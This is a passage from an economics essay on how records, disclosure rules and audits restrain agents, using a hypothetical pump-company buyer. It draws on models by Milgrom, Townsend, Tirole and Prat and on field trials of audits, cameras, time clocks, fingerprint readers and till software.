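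The same reasoning works for any vague statement. If a seller says that his product is of the third, sixth or seventh quality (counting from the worst), the customer reasons that a seller with the seventh would have said so. The customer then rules out the sixth for the same reason and pays the price of the third. Grossman concentrated on a monopolist who will never meet the customer again, since such a seller has the strongest incentive to mislead, and showed that even he discloses the truth.

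Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a short proof for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product of unknown quality θ. The salesman can always hand over everything, so he gives a partial report only if it leaves the customer with at least as high an opinion of the product:

E[θ | his report] ≥ E[θ | all his data].

This is true whatever the data are. But a customer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so both sides average to E[θ] over all the data the salesman might have. Since the left side is never lower than the right, the two must always be equal. The salesman therefore never gains by holding anything back.

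The argument requires records that the principal can easily check and understand. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. The doctor's research on ulcers might be impressive, but a patient would need years of medical training to appreciate it. Limited attention is another obstacle. In a second model by Milgrom, the customer can take in only a few of the salesman's data, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. A director with time to read only three of the buyer's forty files should therefore choose them herself.

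### When nobody knows whether a record exists

Milgrom conceded that his main result treats "I have reported everything I know" as a statement that the customer can verify. He suggested modelling a customer who can't tell how much data the salesman has, but didn't do it himself. Dye (1985) and other economists later showed that people can reveal good news and hide bad news when others can't tell how much they know.

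The pump company has this problem if its buyer sometimes has no file for innocent reasons, for example because he did everything by telephone. Suppose this happens with a quarter of his orders, and the director can't distinguish them from orders whose file the buyer is hiding. The buyer will then hide every file with a score below 33. Of every 100 orders, 25 have no file and an average score of 50, and another 25 have a hidden file and an average score of 17. The orders for which the director sees no file therefore have an average score of 33, so the buyer gains nothing by showing a file with a lower score.

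More generally, let r be the share of orders that have no file, and let t be the score below which he hides the file, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the threshold, showing and hiding must be equally good for him, so

t = [r · ½ + (1 − r)t · ½t] / [r + (1 − r)t], which gives t = √r / (1 + √r).

| Orders without a file | He hides scores below | Orders with a hidden file |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 21% |
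| 25% | 33 | 25% |
| 4% | 17 | 16% |
| 1% | 9 | 9% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |

Because of the square root, a buyer can hide many files even when few are really missing. When one order in a hundred has no file, he can hide nine files for each one that is really missing. This hurts a buyer with nothing to hide, because the director thinks worse of his undocumented orders than they deserve. A buyer who plans to favour his friend can also avoid making a file in the first place.

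The argument works again if the company requires the buyer to keep a file for every order and treats a missing file as a score of 0, whatever the reason. The buyer then gains nothing by withholding a file, so he shows every file he has, and he has a reason to start one before he knows how the order will turn out. The director has to know when a file is due, so she can number the orders consecutively and look for gaps. She also has to apply the rule strictly, because each excuse she accepts makes the next one more believable. This is harsh on an honest buyer whose files burn, though he can usually protect himself by keeping copies.

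In Grossman's model, a law that compels sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying, because sellers disclose voluntarily. But when customers can't tell what a seller knows, he can withhold information by staying silent. Since silence isn't a lie, only a duty to keep and show records can make him disclose.

Courts reason similarly when someone destroys or withholds evidence, which lawyers call drawing an adverse inference. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty socket. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel in court, which he had not done, they should value it as a stone of the finest quality that would fit the socket.

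The socket proved that there had been a jewel. Missing electronic records are often more ambiguous, because people lose them for many innocent reasons, and American federal courts treat them more cautiously. Since 2015, a federal rule has let them presume that lost data were unfavourable to a party only if that party should have preserved the data for the litigation and intended to deprive the other side of them.

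### Records and exchange among strangers

Basu and Waymire argue that making trade between strangers possible is a more basic function of records than checking on employees. People cooperate more readily with someone whose past conduct they remember, and in a small band of hunter-gatherers everyone can remember everyone else. After the first farming settlements appeared 10,000 to 12,000 years ago, groups grew and people traded with more partners than they could keep track of. According to their theory, large groups would have broken up without institutions to hold them together, including the keeping of records outside the brain. Records extended people's memories and let third parties settle disputes about who owed what.

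The theory predicts that permanent records appear when complex exchange between strangers over time becomes more common, and that they develop together with institutions such as law and standard weights. Accounting theory usually assumes that firms and markets come first and then create a demand for accounts. Basu and Waymire think that records also help firms and markets develop, because complex cooperation requires basic records. They found that many features of record-keeping in ancient Mesopotamia fit their theory, but they did not consider this a formal test. In *Accounting Institutions Emerge Very Early in an Economy's Development*, Basu, Kirk and Waymire used ethnographic data on small societies and concluded that record-keeping begins very early and promotes markets, hierarchies and the division of labour. Cause and effect are hard to establish from such data, because a society that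 trades more also has more to write down.

*Recordkeeping Alters Economic History by Promoting Reciprocity* (Basu, Dickhaut and colleagues, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment in which only some participants could keep records. The participants played the investment game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. An investor receives 10 units of money and sends any part of it, x, to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee chooses an amount, y, to return. The investor ends up with 10 − x + y and the trustee with 3x − y.

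If the investor sends everything and the trustee returns half of the 30 units, each ends up with 15. But in a single round, a trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing. In practice, people usually do better. In the 1995 experiment, investors had $10 each, sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66.

Miwa (2012) describes the 2009 experiment in detail in *Economic Decision-Making and Accounting Recordkeeping*. Participants played ten rounds with the same partners, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Some played in pairs, and others in groups of five investors and five trustees, where everyone dealt with five partners at once and each investor received 10 units per trustee. In some sessions, players could type notes into an on-screen box and consult them before deciding. The other sessions had no box, and players could not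 bring in paper or pencils.

In the groups, 78 percent of the players who could take notes did so, and 54 percent started in the first round. In the pairs, where each player had only one partner to remember, 50 percent took notes and 18 percent started in the first round. Nearly all the note-takers wrote down numbers.

The researchers then compared groups with and without notes. Investors with notes based their last investments more closely on what each trustee had returned earlier. The trustees' last decisions also depended more closely on what investors had sent them, though only for the second five rounds. To measure reputation, the researchers gave each player a running score. An investor gained two points for sending 9 or 10 units and lost two for sending 0 or 1. A trustee gained two for returning at least one and a half times what the investor had sent, and lost two for returning less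 than half of it. (Less extreme choices earned or cost one point or none.)

The scores of investors and trustees were more closely related in the groups with notes, which suggests that generous players traded more with each other. With notes, investors also differentiated more between trustees, and trustees more often returned exactly half of what they received. In the last five rounds, investors' earnings varied less with notes, which the researchers interpreted as lower risk in trading. All these differences were statistically significant.

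The experiment tested exchange between peers and left out most of what makes the pump company's problem hard. Investors could work out exactly what each trustee had received and returned, so there was no hidden action. Players chose whether to take notes and what to write, and the notes were private, so nobody could use them to convince a partner or a judge. The results are good evidence that records help people remember whom to trust, but the experiment did not test whether records help people prove what happened.

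Miwa tried a version closer to bookkeeping, in which players had to write down what they received and paid after every round and calculate their profit. This was a small pilot with six rounds, three sessions and unpaid students from two university seminars. Investors with records again responded more to the trustees' past conduct. But records made no significant difference to how trustees responded to investors or to how much investors' earnings varied.

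Records might even do harm when people deal with a single partner. For *An experimental analysis of the effect of recordkeeping over direct reciprocity*, accounting students in Brazil played ten rounds in fixed pairs without notes. A random half of the pairs then had to keep notes for another ten rounds, while the rest continued without them. From the first ten rounds to the second, the average amount trustees returned fell from about 9.6 to 8.9 units in the pairs that started keeping notes and rose from about 8.3 to 9.9 in the others. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, and the researchers thought people had taken the notes as a form of monitoring and become less willing to reciprocate.

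But this is fairly weak evidence of harm. The fall in the group with notes was not significant by itself, and that group started higher. The researchers also excluded four of that group's sixteen pairs for not following the instructions, and none from the other group.

Other experiments come closer to trade among strangers. In Duffy, Xie and Lee's *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers* (2011), players were paired at random each round. The investor chose whether to invest, and the trustee then chose whether to keep everything or return part of it. Without information about past conduct, investors trusted and trustees reciprocated only about a third of the time. Showing investors the trustee's previous choice helped when the players had first played without it, but removing it later made no significant difference. Showing them a longer history helped in either order. Money can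 also support such trade, but Bigoni, Camera and Casari's *Money is more than memory* (2018) found that a public record of past actions did not work the same way as money, although economic theory suggests that it should.

Duffy and colleagues also ran sessions in which investors could pay a small fee to see a trustee's history. Only about a quarter of them did. Trust and reciprocity were still significantly higher than in sessions where no history was available, even though trustees never knew whether their investor had looked.

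## Auditing records: theory and field trials

The pump company's buyer may keep a complete file on every order, but the files won't restrain him if he is sure nobody reads them. Reading them takes time, so the company has to decide how many orders to audit.

Suppose that favouring his friend's foundry on one order brings the buyer lunches and tickets worth €100 to him. If an audit exposes him, he loses a bonus of €500. When the company audits a share p of its orders at random, cheating earns him 100 − 500p on average. That is zero when p is 20 percent, so auditing one order in five is enough to deter a buyer who cares only about money and doesn't mind risk. If audits expose only half of the dishonest orders they cover, the company has to audit 40 percent. In general, it needs

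p = g / (qF),

where g is the buyer's gain from cheating, F is what exposure costs him, and q is the chance that an audit of a dishonest order exposes him. With these numbers, if q is below 20 percent, even auditing every order doesn't deter him. A file without the rival foundries' quotes may well leave q that low.

### Limits on penalties

A heavier penalty could also reduce the cost of auditing, because it can make up for a small chance of detection, as Becker (1968) explained in *Crime and Punishment*. Under the formula, if exposure cost the buyer €50,000, the company would need to audit only one order in 500.

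But the buyer may not have €50,000. Usually the worst his employer can do is dismiss him, so he loses only the difference between this job and the next one he finds. A heavy penalty for small offences also removes the reason to avoid large ones, since a buyer who would be dismissed for accepting a lunch faces no greater penalty for accepting a car.

Suppose auditors wrongly find fault with one in fifty of the honest orders they audit. At an audit rate of 20 percent, an honest buyer loses €500 on one order in 250. With the rare audits and the heavy penalty, he loses €50,000 on one order in 25,000. The average loss is €2 per order in both cases, but few people would take a job with the second risk unless it paid much better. A director who would have to ruin a colleague over football tickets may also prefer not to look closely, which lowers q.

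### Checking after bad results

The company can also save money by choosing which orders to audit. Suppose favouritism always leads to a high price, while an honest order turns out expensive one time in ten. The company can then audit a fifth of the expensive orders and none of the others. A dishonest buyer still faces a 20 percent chance of an audit on each order, but if the buyer is honest, the company audits only two orders in a hundred instead of twenty. If only half of the favoured orders turn out expensive, the company has to audit 40 percent of the expensive ones to keep that 20 percent chance, which means auditing four in a hundred of an honest buyer's orders. But once a buyer knows what counts as expensive, he can keep his friend's prices just below that level, so the company should also audit a few of the other orders at random.

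In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) worked out what kind of contract suits such checks. Suppose an investor finances a foundry whose yearly profit is equally likely to be anything from zero to €100,000. Only the owner sees the profit, and an audit costs €5,000. The owner agrees to pay the investor €40,000 a year. If he says he can't, the investor audits the books and takes whatever profit there is. The owner then has no reason to falsely claim he can't pay, since he would lose the whole profit.

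The investor receives an average of €32,000 a year and audits in 40 percent of years, which costs her an average of €2,000 a year. She could also get €32,000 by auditing every year and taking 64 percent of the profit, but then the audits would cost her €5,000 a year. The payment has to be the same in every year without an audit, because otherwise the owner would always report whichever profit led to the smallest payment. The contract is therefore an ordinary loan, with an audit if the owner defaults. Townsend noted that random audits can be cheaper still.

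### Why a principal may not audit

So far we have assumed that the buyer believes the audit rate the company announces. Suppose this stops him from cheating. Each audit then costs the company €20 of a colleague's time and finds nothing, so the director is tempted to skip it. If the buyer expects her to skip audits, he will start cheating again. Townsend's investor has the same problem. If the owner reports a bad year only when it is true, the investor already knows what an audit will find.

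Economists model this situation as an inspection game, in which the director decides whether to audit and the buyer decides whether to cheat. Suppose favouritism makes the company overpay the foundry by €400, which the company recovers if an audit exposes it. If the director always audited, the buyer would be honest and she would want to stop auditing, but if she never audited, he would always cheat and she would want to start. In the only stable outcome, she audits some of the time and he cheats some of the time, and neither can predict what the other will do.

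If a share x of orders is dishonest, an audit recovers 400x on average and costs 20, so the director is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when x is 5 percent. As before, the buyer is indifferent between honesty and dishonesty when the director audits 20 percent of orders. At these rates, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

The company then loses €20 per order, €4 on audits and €16 on overpayments that no audit catches. If the company could commit to auditing slightly more than 20 percent of orders, whatever the director expected to find, the buyer would be honest and the company would lose only about €4 per order.

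| Case | Orders audited | Dishonest orders | Company's loss per order | Loss if it can bind itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 20% | 5% | €20 | €4 |
| Exposure costs the buyer €1,000 | 10% | 5% | €20 | €2 |
| An audit costs €10 | 20% | 2.5% | €10 | €2 |
| Audits expose half of the cheating | 40% | 10% | €40 | €8 |

Doubling the penalty doesn't reduce cheating in this game, because the director responds by auditing half as often. Tsebelis (1989) made this argument about speeding drivers and the police in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. The argument assumes that both sides calculate precisely and know each other's payoffs, which real buyers and directors rarely do. But easier or more revealing audits do reduce cheating in the game. If a colleague can check a file in half the time, the share of dishonest orders halves, even though the director audits no more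 often.

A company can commit itself to auditing by giving the audits to someone whose job is to do a fixed number of them, whether or not they find anything. It can also draw the orders to be audited by lot and announce which ones were drawn, so that everyone would notice if the director skipped one.

### Auditors who side with the agent

A separate auditor may have his own interests. Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, added a supervisor between the principal and the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of what the agent did or knew. He can't forge proof, but he can hide it, and the agent may pay him to do so.

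The pump company's buyer would pay an auditor up to €500 to hide a damaging file. If the auditor accepts €250, being caught costs the buyer only €250, and the company has to audit 40 percent of orders to deter him. If the auditor accepts €80, cheating pays even when every order is audited, so auditing more orders only moves more money from the buyer to the auditor.

In Tirole's model, the principal prevents bribery by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the agent would pay him to hide it. If the buyer would pay €500 to hide a case that recovers only €400, the company has to offer the auditor a €500 reward. This can still be worthwhile, because a buyer who can't bribe the auditor has no reason to cheat, so the company will rarely have to pay the reward. A heavier penalty makes the problem worse, since the buyer will offer a larger bribe to avoid it. If the auditor can forge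 evidence, the reward also gives him a reason to accuse honest buyers.

### Certain audits in Indonesian villages

The effect of more audits is therefore hard to predict where auditors may be corrupt. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested this effect in 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme. An elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and had to account for all the money. Its members could steal by agreeing on inflated receipts with a supplier, or by billing for labour that villagers had given for free.

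The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of these road projects. Olken randomly chose subdistricts containing 283 villages, where officials learned before building began that the agency would certainly audit them and read out its findings at a village meeting. During construction, the auditors visited one village in each of these subdistricts, mainly to show that the threat was real. They audited all 283 villages after the roads were finished.

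Olken measured theft by comparing each village's accounts with an independent estimate of what its road had cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each road and measured the layers of material, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand blows off the truck even when nobody steals, so the team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

About 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the main road items was missing in villages with the usual small chance of an audit, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit with certainty. Across several estimates, Olken put the average reduction at about eight percentage points. The evidence is only moderately strong. The result for roads alone narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it was significant when Olken included smaller works such as culverts and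 retaining walls. In one version of the analysis, which effectively left out 13 of the 50 groups of villages, the reduction for roads was only 4.8 points and could be due to chance.

The trial separated the effect of the threat of an audit from the effect of anything the auditors did on site. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages already visited during construction did not differ significantly from those still waiting for a visit. Olken also checked whether officials had only improved their bookkeeping. The change seemed to come from more spending on the roads, though this result was not statistically significant.

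Nearly all the missing money came from overstated quantities, while the prices in the accounts were about right. Anyone can check the price of gravel with a supplier, but measuring how much of it is in a road requires digging into it. The foundry that delivers 40 tonnes and bills for 50 relies on the same difficulty.

About 20 percent of spending was still missing even though the officials knew that an audit was coming. In the formula, p was 100 percent but q was low. Auditors found faults in 90 percent of the villages, but mostly in the paperwork. In half of the villages the daily ledger broke the rules, and in 38 percent the team had not followed the procedure for inviting bids. Such faults rarely prove theft, but villages with better administrative scores from the auditors also had less money missing. This suggests that the auditors were not completely corrupt, but often had suspicious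 records and no proof.

Officials also had little to fear from the courts, because village-level prosecutions were rare, but they had more to fear from their neighbours. Olken estimated that missing spending fell to about 6 percent in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years. An earlier version of the paper (Olken 2005) reports that audits were particularly effective where the previous election result pointed to a close race. He did not assign elections at random, so villages with an election coming up may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern is what the formula predicts when exposure harms the official more.

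Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditing themselves. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, since villagers on Java consider it rude to attend uninvited. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent and reduced the money missing from wages, but total missing spending did not fall significantly. Olken suggests that workers had a strong personal reason to check their own pay, whereas each villager could leave checking the rocks to others. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which kept village leaders from passing them to their supporters.

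### Cameras in schools

In Olken's villages, officials had to guess the consequences of an audit. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) studied a record that determined teachers' pay by a fixed formula. Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, ran about 150 village schools, each with one teacher, so a school closed when its teacher was absent. The charity could rarely visit the schools, and before the trial teachers were absent 44 percent of the time.

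Seva Mandir gave cameras to the teachers of 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped each picture with a time and date that the teacher couldn't alter unnoticed. A day counted as worked if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. Teachers earned 500 rupees for a month with up to ten days of work and 50 rupees for each further day. In 56 comparison schools, teachers got 1,000 rupees a month (about $23) however often they came. Seva Mandir reminded them that it could dismiss them for repeated absence but dismissed nobody during the trial.

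The researchers measured attendance by separate unannounced visits. Over 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent 21 percent of the time and teachers without them 42 percent. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests.

Teachers seldom used the photographs to hide an absence. Duflo and colleagues compared the photographs with their own visits on 1,337 days. On 54 of those days, or 4 percent, the teacher was absent between two valid photographs.

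The trial combined daily recording with pay by the day, and no group had cameras without the pay. To separate the two effects, the researchers first compared attendance at the end of one month with attendance at the start of the next. A teacher who had worked only five days and had five working days left could earn nothing extra by coming, although the camera would still record him. On the first day of the next month, he could again work toward extra pay. Attendance jumped then among teachers who had fallen short of ten days, but not among those who had already been earning extra.

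The researchers then used data from the camera schools to model how teachers decide each day whether to work. With the extra pay set to zero, one of their preferred versions predicted 12.9 days of work a month, the same as the average in the comparison schools. Pay alone could therefore explain the whole difference between the two groups, and daily recording by itself seemed to have no effect. This conclusion depends on the version used, because the simplest one predicted only 1.3 days. When Seva Mandir later changed its pay rules, the preferred versions predicted between 17.8 and 20.2 days a month, fairly close to the 17.4 days that teachers worked.

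Even on this reading, the scheme needed the cameras, because Seva Mandir couldn't have paid teachers in remote villages by the day without them. The record was useful because it made a different contract possible, which is also the role of a signal in Holmström's theory.

### Time clocks for nurses

Seva Mandir then tried something similar with government nurses in the same district, with much less success. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes the trial. The charity installed time-and-date stamping machines in rural health centres, and each nurse had to stamp and sign a register on the wall three times a day. Seva Mandir collected the registers and passed the results to the health administration, which had announced penalties. A nurse absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence. If she was absent that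 often in a second month, the government would suspend her.

In one part of the trial, Seva Mandir monitored the nurses on Mondays in 33 randomly chosen centres with one nurse each, and 39 similar centres served as controls. In the first six months, researchers making surprise visits on Mondays found the nurse present 59 percent of the time in the monitored centres and 30 percent in the others. In the next eight months, they found her present 43 percent of the time in both groups. A second part, in centres with two nurses, took a different course but also ended with almost no effect. Within 18 months of its start, the scheme was completely ineffective.

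As nurses came less often, the number of unexcused absences in the registers stayed about the same. The registers instead recorded more "exempt days", when a nurse was supposed to be at a meeting or working in the field, and more days with a broken machine.

Some stamping machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp until she met the monitor to get another, so she could avoid stamping by avoiding the monitor. Seva Mandir later prevented this by requiring nurses to bring broken machines to an office themselves.

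The exempt days were harder to verify, because only the nurses' supervisors, who also applied the pay cuts, could tell whether they were genuine. Banerjee and colleagues asked the supervisors for their lists of exempt days, but the supervisors wouldn't share them. The researchers did establish that the number of official meetings had not risen. The increase in exempt days came from activities such as surveys and vaccination rounds, where nobody could check whether the nurse was there.

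The supervisors may not have taken any money for approving excuses. According to the researchers, the idea of incentives came from the head of the district, while the health officials below him had to deal with the nurses' complaints. By approving excuses, they avoided refusing openly, and since everyone was following the rules on paper, the head of the district had no grounds to discipline anyone. Tirole's remedy of paying the supervisor for evidence would have been difficult here, because the supervisor was part of the administration that was supposed to act on it. The villagers didn't press for enforcement either, and the number of patients did not rise even while the nurses were coming to work.

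### Fingerprints in Karnataka

A government may be more likely to enforce a scheme it designed itself. In 2010, the health authorities of Karnataka, India, planned to record attendance at primary health centres with fingerprint readers. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017), in *The devil is in the details*, report a trial in which 140 of 322 centres, chosen at random, received the devices. Staff scanned a thumb on arrival and departure, and each centre sent the data to the state capital daily by mobile phone. The state meant to subtract unauthorised absences from staff leave, which was a financial penalty because staff could exchange unused leave for cash.

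Staff attendance rose by 14.7 percent (not percentage points). The increase came from nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists, whose attendance rose by 18 percent. Doctors, who had been present only 36 percent of the time before the trial, showed no measurable improvement. The share of babies born weighing less than 2,500 grams fell by 4.6 percentage points, so the extra hours from lower-ranking staff may have helped patients.

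The state never followed through on the deductions. *Deal with the Devil* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, explains why they were difficult. The state had to compare the fingerprints with the exemptions, send the absent person a memo and consider the reply. If it rejected the excuse, the subdistrict officer could ask the health centre's doctor to reduce that person's annual leave. The doctor kept these leave records for everyone at the centre, including himself. To deduct leave saved up from earlier years, the officer had to present the case to a director, who passed it to another department. Very few absent employees received the memo.

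Doctors could also excuse themselves for up to five days a month. Further absences needed the subdistrict officer's approval. The state repeatedly told these officers to grant it rarely, but they approved almost every request. When Dhaliwal and Hanna asked the officers to rank their health centres from best to worst, the rankings were unrelated to attendance. The officers expected doctors to turn up on about half of the required days.

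They had some reason to be lenient. Doctors could earn more in private practice, many rural posts were already vacant, and the state feared losing the doctors it had. Nurses, by contrast, had better pay and conditions in public jobs than in private ones. Doctors and nurses at centres with fingerprint readers were less satisfied with their work, and fewer nurses, technicians and pharmacists asked to transfer there.

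The trial came closer than the camera trial to testing a record without a penalty. The record had some effect among the lower-ranking staff, although none of them lost any leave. They may have expected deductions at first, or they may have disliked a superior seeing that they came late, since much of the improvement was in the morning. The overall effect held for about ten months and then weakened somewhat as the pilot wound down.

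### Software that reads the till

Restaurant tills record every sale, but waiters can still steal by cancelling a sale after the customer has paid cash, or by moving a drink from a paid bill to another customer's bill. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 American restaurants from five chains that installed software to detect these thefts. Each week, the software sent the manager a list of cases so blatant that the waiter could not explain them away.

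The restaurants had used the same type of till before, and the old data contained traces of theft that the managers had not seen. The software therefore made an existing record easier to audit, which reduces cheating in the inspection game. In the Indian trials, by contrast, the record itself was new.

The vendor installed the software at different times, based on its installation team's schedule rather than the restaurants' needs. The researchers compared changes in restaurants that had just received it with changes in those still waiting. In the 2013 draft of the paper, they estimated that identifiable theft fell by 22 percent, or $24 a week per restaurant, and that the effect grew over the first three months. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7 percent.

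The rise in revenue was more than a hundred times as large as the fall in identifiable theft. Part of the rise may have come from a fall in theft that the software couldn't identify. The researchers also suggest that waiters who could no longer steal tried to earn more in tips by selling more and serving customers better. Tips rose from 14.8 percent of the bill to about 15.1 percent. The published version of *Cleaning House* also considers other explanations, such as ideas of fairness and a general feeling of being supervised. The installation dates were not random, so some of the rise in revenue could also have had causes unrelated to theft, although the researchers found no sign that the schedule depended on a restaurant's sales.

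Most of the improvement came from waiters who stayed and changed their behaviour. Those with a record of theft were more likely to leave than others, but rarely within two weeks of appearing in a report, so managers probably hadn't dismissed them. Pierce and colleagues note that this fits a 1989 observation that firms rarely use Becker's combination of little monitoring and heavy punishment. The managers seem to have responded more mildly. Waiters with no known thefts worked about two more hours a week after the installation, while known thieves' hours stayed the same.

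### Who can excuse the agent

Neither the quality of the record nor the severity of the announced penalty explains which of these schemes worked. The nurses' time stamps were about as hard to falsify as the teachers' photographs, and the fingerprint readers were more sophisticated than either. Nurses could lose their jobs under the rules, while a teacher lost 50 rupees for a missed day.

The schemes differed more in who decided what happened after a bad record, and what that person could gain or lose. Seva Mandir employed the teachers, wanted its schools open and paid by a formula that left little room for excuses. A restaurant manager has good reason to want the takings in the till. In the Indonesian villages, the people at the meeting had a worse road because of the theft, and they could vote the village head out at the next election. But the nurses' supervisors got only complaints from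 enforcing the rules, and the officials in Karnataka risked losing doctors they could not replace. Records reduced misconduct substantially and lastingly only where the people who dealt with a bad record had reason not to excuse the agent, or had no power to.

None of the five studies varied enforcement at random, so this explanation rests on comparing different workers, employers and countries. The best support comes from differences within studies that kept the same method of recording. The nurses came to work while the administration was cutting pay for absence, and stopped coming as it excused more absences. In Karnataka, fingerprint readers improved attendance among nurses and technicians but not among doctors, who were given more leeway by the state. But the lower-ranking staff there improved without any deductions, so a record can have a modest effect for some months even when nobody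 enforces the rules.

For the pump company, this makes the choice of auditor as important as the choice of records. If the purchasing director audits the buyer herself, and he is the only person who knows the foundries, she may accept his excuses to avoid losing him. A colleague in finance would have less reason to accept them, because that colleague would not have to find the next supplier of castings if the buyer left.

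## When being on record makes decisions worse

Even a strict and honest auditor can make the buyer's decisions worse. Holmström's theorem implies that an informative record can only help the company, but it assumes that the agent has one task and that the principal decides in advance how she will use what she sees. A real buyer has several tasks, and his director forms opinions about him that no contract governs.

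### Work that leaves no record

To get good prices, the pump company's buyer phones foundries and files their quotes. To check quality, he visits a foundry, looks at its moulds and talks to the people who pour the metal. These visits leave almost no record. If the director judges him by the file, he will spend more time on quotes and less at the foundries, and some castings will probably crack.

As Holmström explains in his Nobel lecture, he and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. In their simplest model, an agent with one task earns a fixed wage plus a share α of what he produces. The best share is

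α = 1 / (1 + r · σ² · c″),

where r measures how much the agent dislikes risk, σ² how noisy the measure of his work is, and c″ how quickly extra effort becomes harder for him. If the company can measure the buyer's savings exactly, σ² is zero and α is 1, so he should keep every euro he saves.

A second task can reverse this answer. Suppose the company can't do without the visits, nobody can measure them, and an hour at a foundry tires the buyer exactly as much as an hour on quotes. Any bonus for savings then makes an hour on quotes pay him more than an hour at a foundry, so he stops visiting. The company therefore does best to pay no bonus. The buyer will still work as many hours as he is willing to for his salary, and since he doesn't mind how he divides them, he will divide them as the company asks.

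In less extreme cases, the company has to compare the gain on one task with the loss on the other. Suppose the buyer willingly spends ten hours a week on each task, and a bonus for savings makes him spend two more hours on prices for every hour he takes from quality. An hour on prices is worth €30 to the company, and an hour on quality is worth €90.

| Bonus for savings | Hours on prices | Hours on quality | Value to the company |
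|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | €1,200 |
| Small | 20 | 5 | €1,050 |
| Large | 30 | 0 | €900 |

The bonus makes him work longer, but it leaves the company worse off even before the company pays it. The company could gain only if an hour spent on quality were worth less than €60.

The company can cut the bonus so that the buyer loses less pay when he visits a foundry. How far it should cut depends on how precisely it can measure quality and how much the two tasks compete for his time. A smaller bonus also leaves the buyer with less to lose if an audit exposes him, so the company has to audit more often. The company can also record quality, for instance by testing castings when they arrive, even if the tests are crude, or it can ask a colleague to inspect the foundries.

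Employees may also produce the record without doing the work. Wells Fargo, an American bank, measured its branch managers daily and rewarded them for selling more products to each customer. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts that customers knew nothing about. According to Holmström, these accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, after incentives based on pupils' test results were introduced, an investigation found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a test in 2009. The teachers with cameras in Rajasthan could likewise have turned up and taught nothing, but their pupils' test scores rose, so attendance was probably a close enough measure of what the charity wanted.

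### Choosing what an able buyer would choose

A buyer with a single task may still decide badly if he wants to look competent. Suppose the pump company often chooses between an established foundry, A, and a newcomer, B. A is the right choice in 70 percent of cases. Half of all buyers are competent and always judge correctly which foundry is better. The rest guess A or B with equal probability. No buyer knows whether he is competent, and each wants the director to think he is.

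If all buyers follow their own reading, they are right 75 percent of the time, because the able ones are always right and the others half the time. The able buyers then choose A in 70 percent of cases and the others in 50 percent. A director who sees only the choice can work out how likely the buyer is to be able:

P(able | chose A) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.58

P(able | chose B) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375

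Because choosing A makes a buyer look better, a buyer whose reading is B will still choose A, even though B is right in 56 percent of such cases. Every buyer therefore picks A and is right only 70 percent of the time. The director learns nothing about which buyers are able, because they all make the same choice.

If the director waits to judge the buyer until she knows which foundry was right, a wrong choice proves that he was guessing, because an able buyer who follows his reading is never wrong. After a right choice, whether A or B, the chance that he is able rises to two thirds. A buyer who reads B can expect her to put that chance at an average of 0.56 × ⅔ = 0.375 if he chooses B, but only 0.44 × ⅔ = 0.29 if he chooses A. He therefore does better by choosing B, and accuracy returns to 75 percent.

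She doesn't have to learn the outcome every time, as long as the buyer can't predict when she will. Let k be the chance that she learns it. A buyer who reads B and chooses A can expect 0.29k + 0.58(1 − k), which is less than 0.375 once k exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent.

The distinction between seeing an agent's action and seeing its consequence comes from Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). He found that the more often a principal sees consequences, the more of an agent's actions she can see without making the agent conform.

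In Prat's example, agents conform even though the principal sees every outcome. Suppose that, at the pump company, the newcomer is the better foundry half the time. An able buyer always recognises a better newcomer but has to guess when the newcomer is worse, while other buyers always guess. A buyer who picks a worse newcomer reveals nothing about his ability, since an able buyer could make the same mistake. But a buyer who stays with the old foundry when the newcomer is better proves that he isn't able. All buyers therefore pick the newcomer, and they are right half the time instead of five times in eight.

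The director would then do better to see only whether each purchase worked out, not what the buyer chose. Prat showed that, in general, the principal should not see the agent's action when one of the agent's possible judgments of the case would be much stronger evidence of ability than the other. In the example, the director can safely see both the choice and the outcome if able buyers also recognise a worse newcomer at least three times in four.

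Once the buyer has chosen, the principal may find it hard not to look. She can always learn something about him from his choice, and she learns most in the cases where she should have promised not to look. Investors in mutual funds come close to keeping such a promise, because they typically choose funds by their yearly returns. Prat cites a 1992 finding that American pension funds, whose investors discuss strategy with the managers, did worse than mutual funds. This fits his theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

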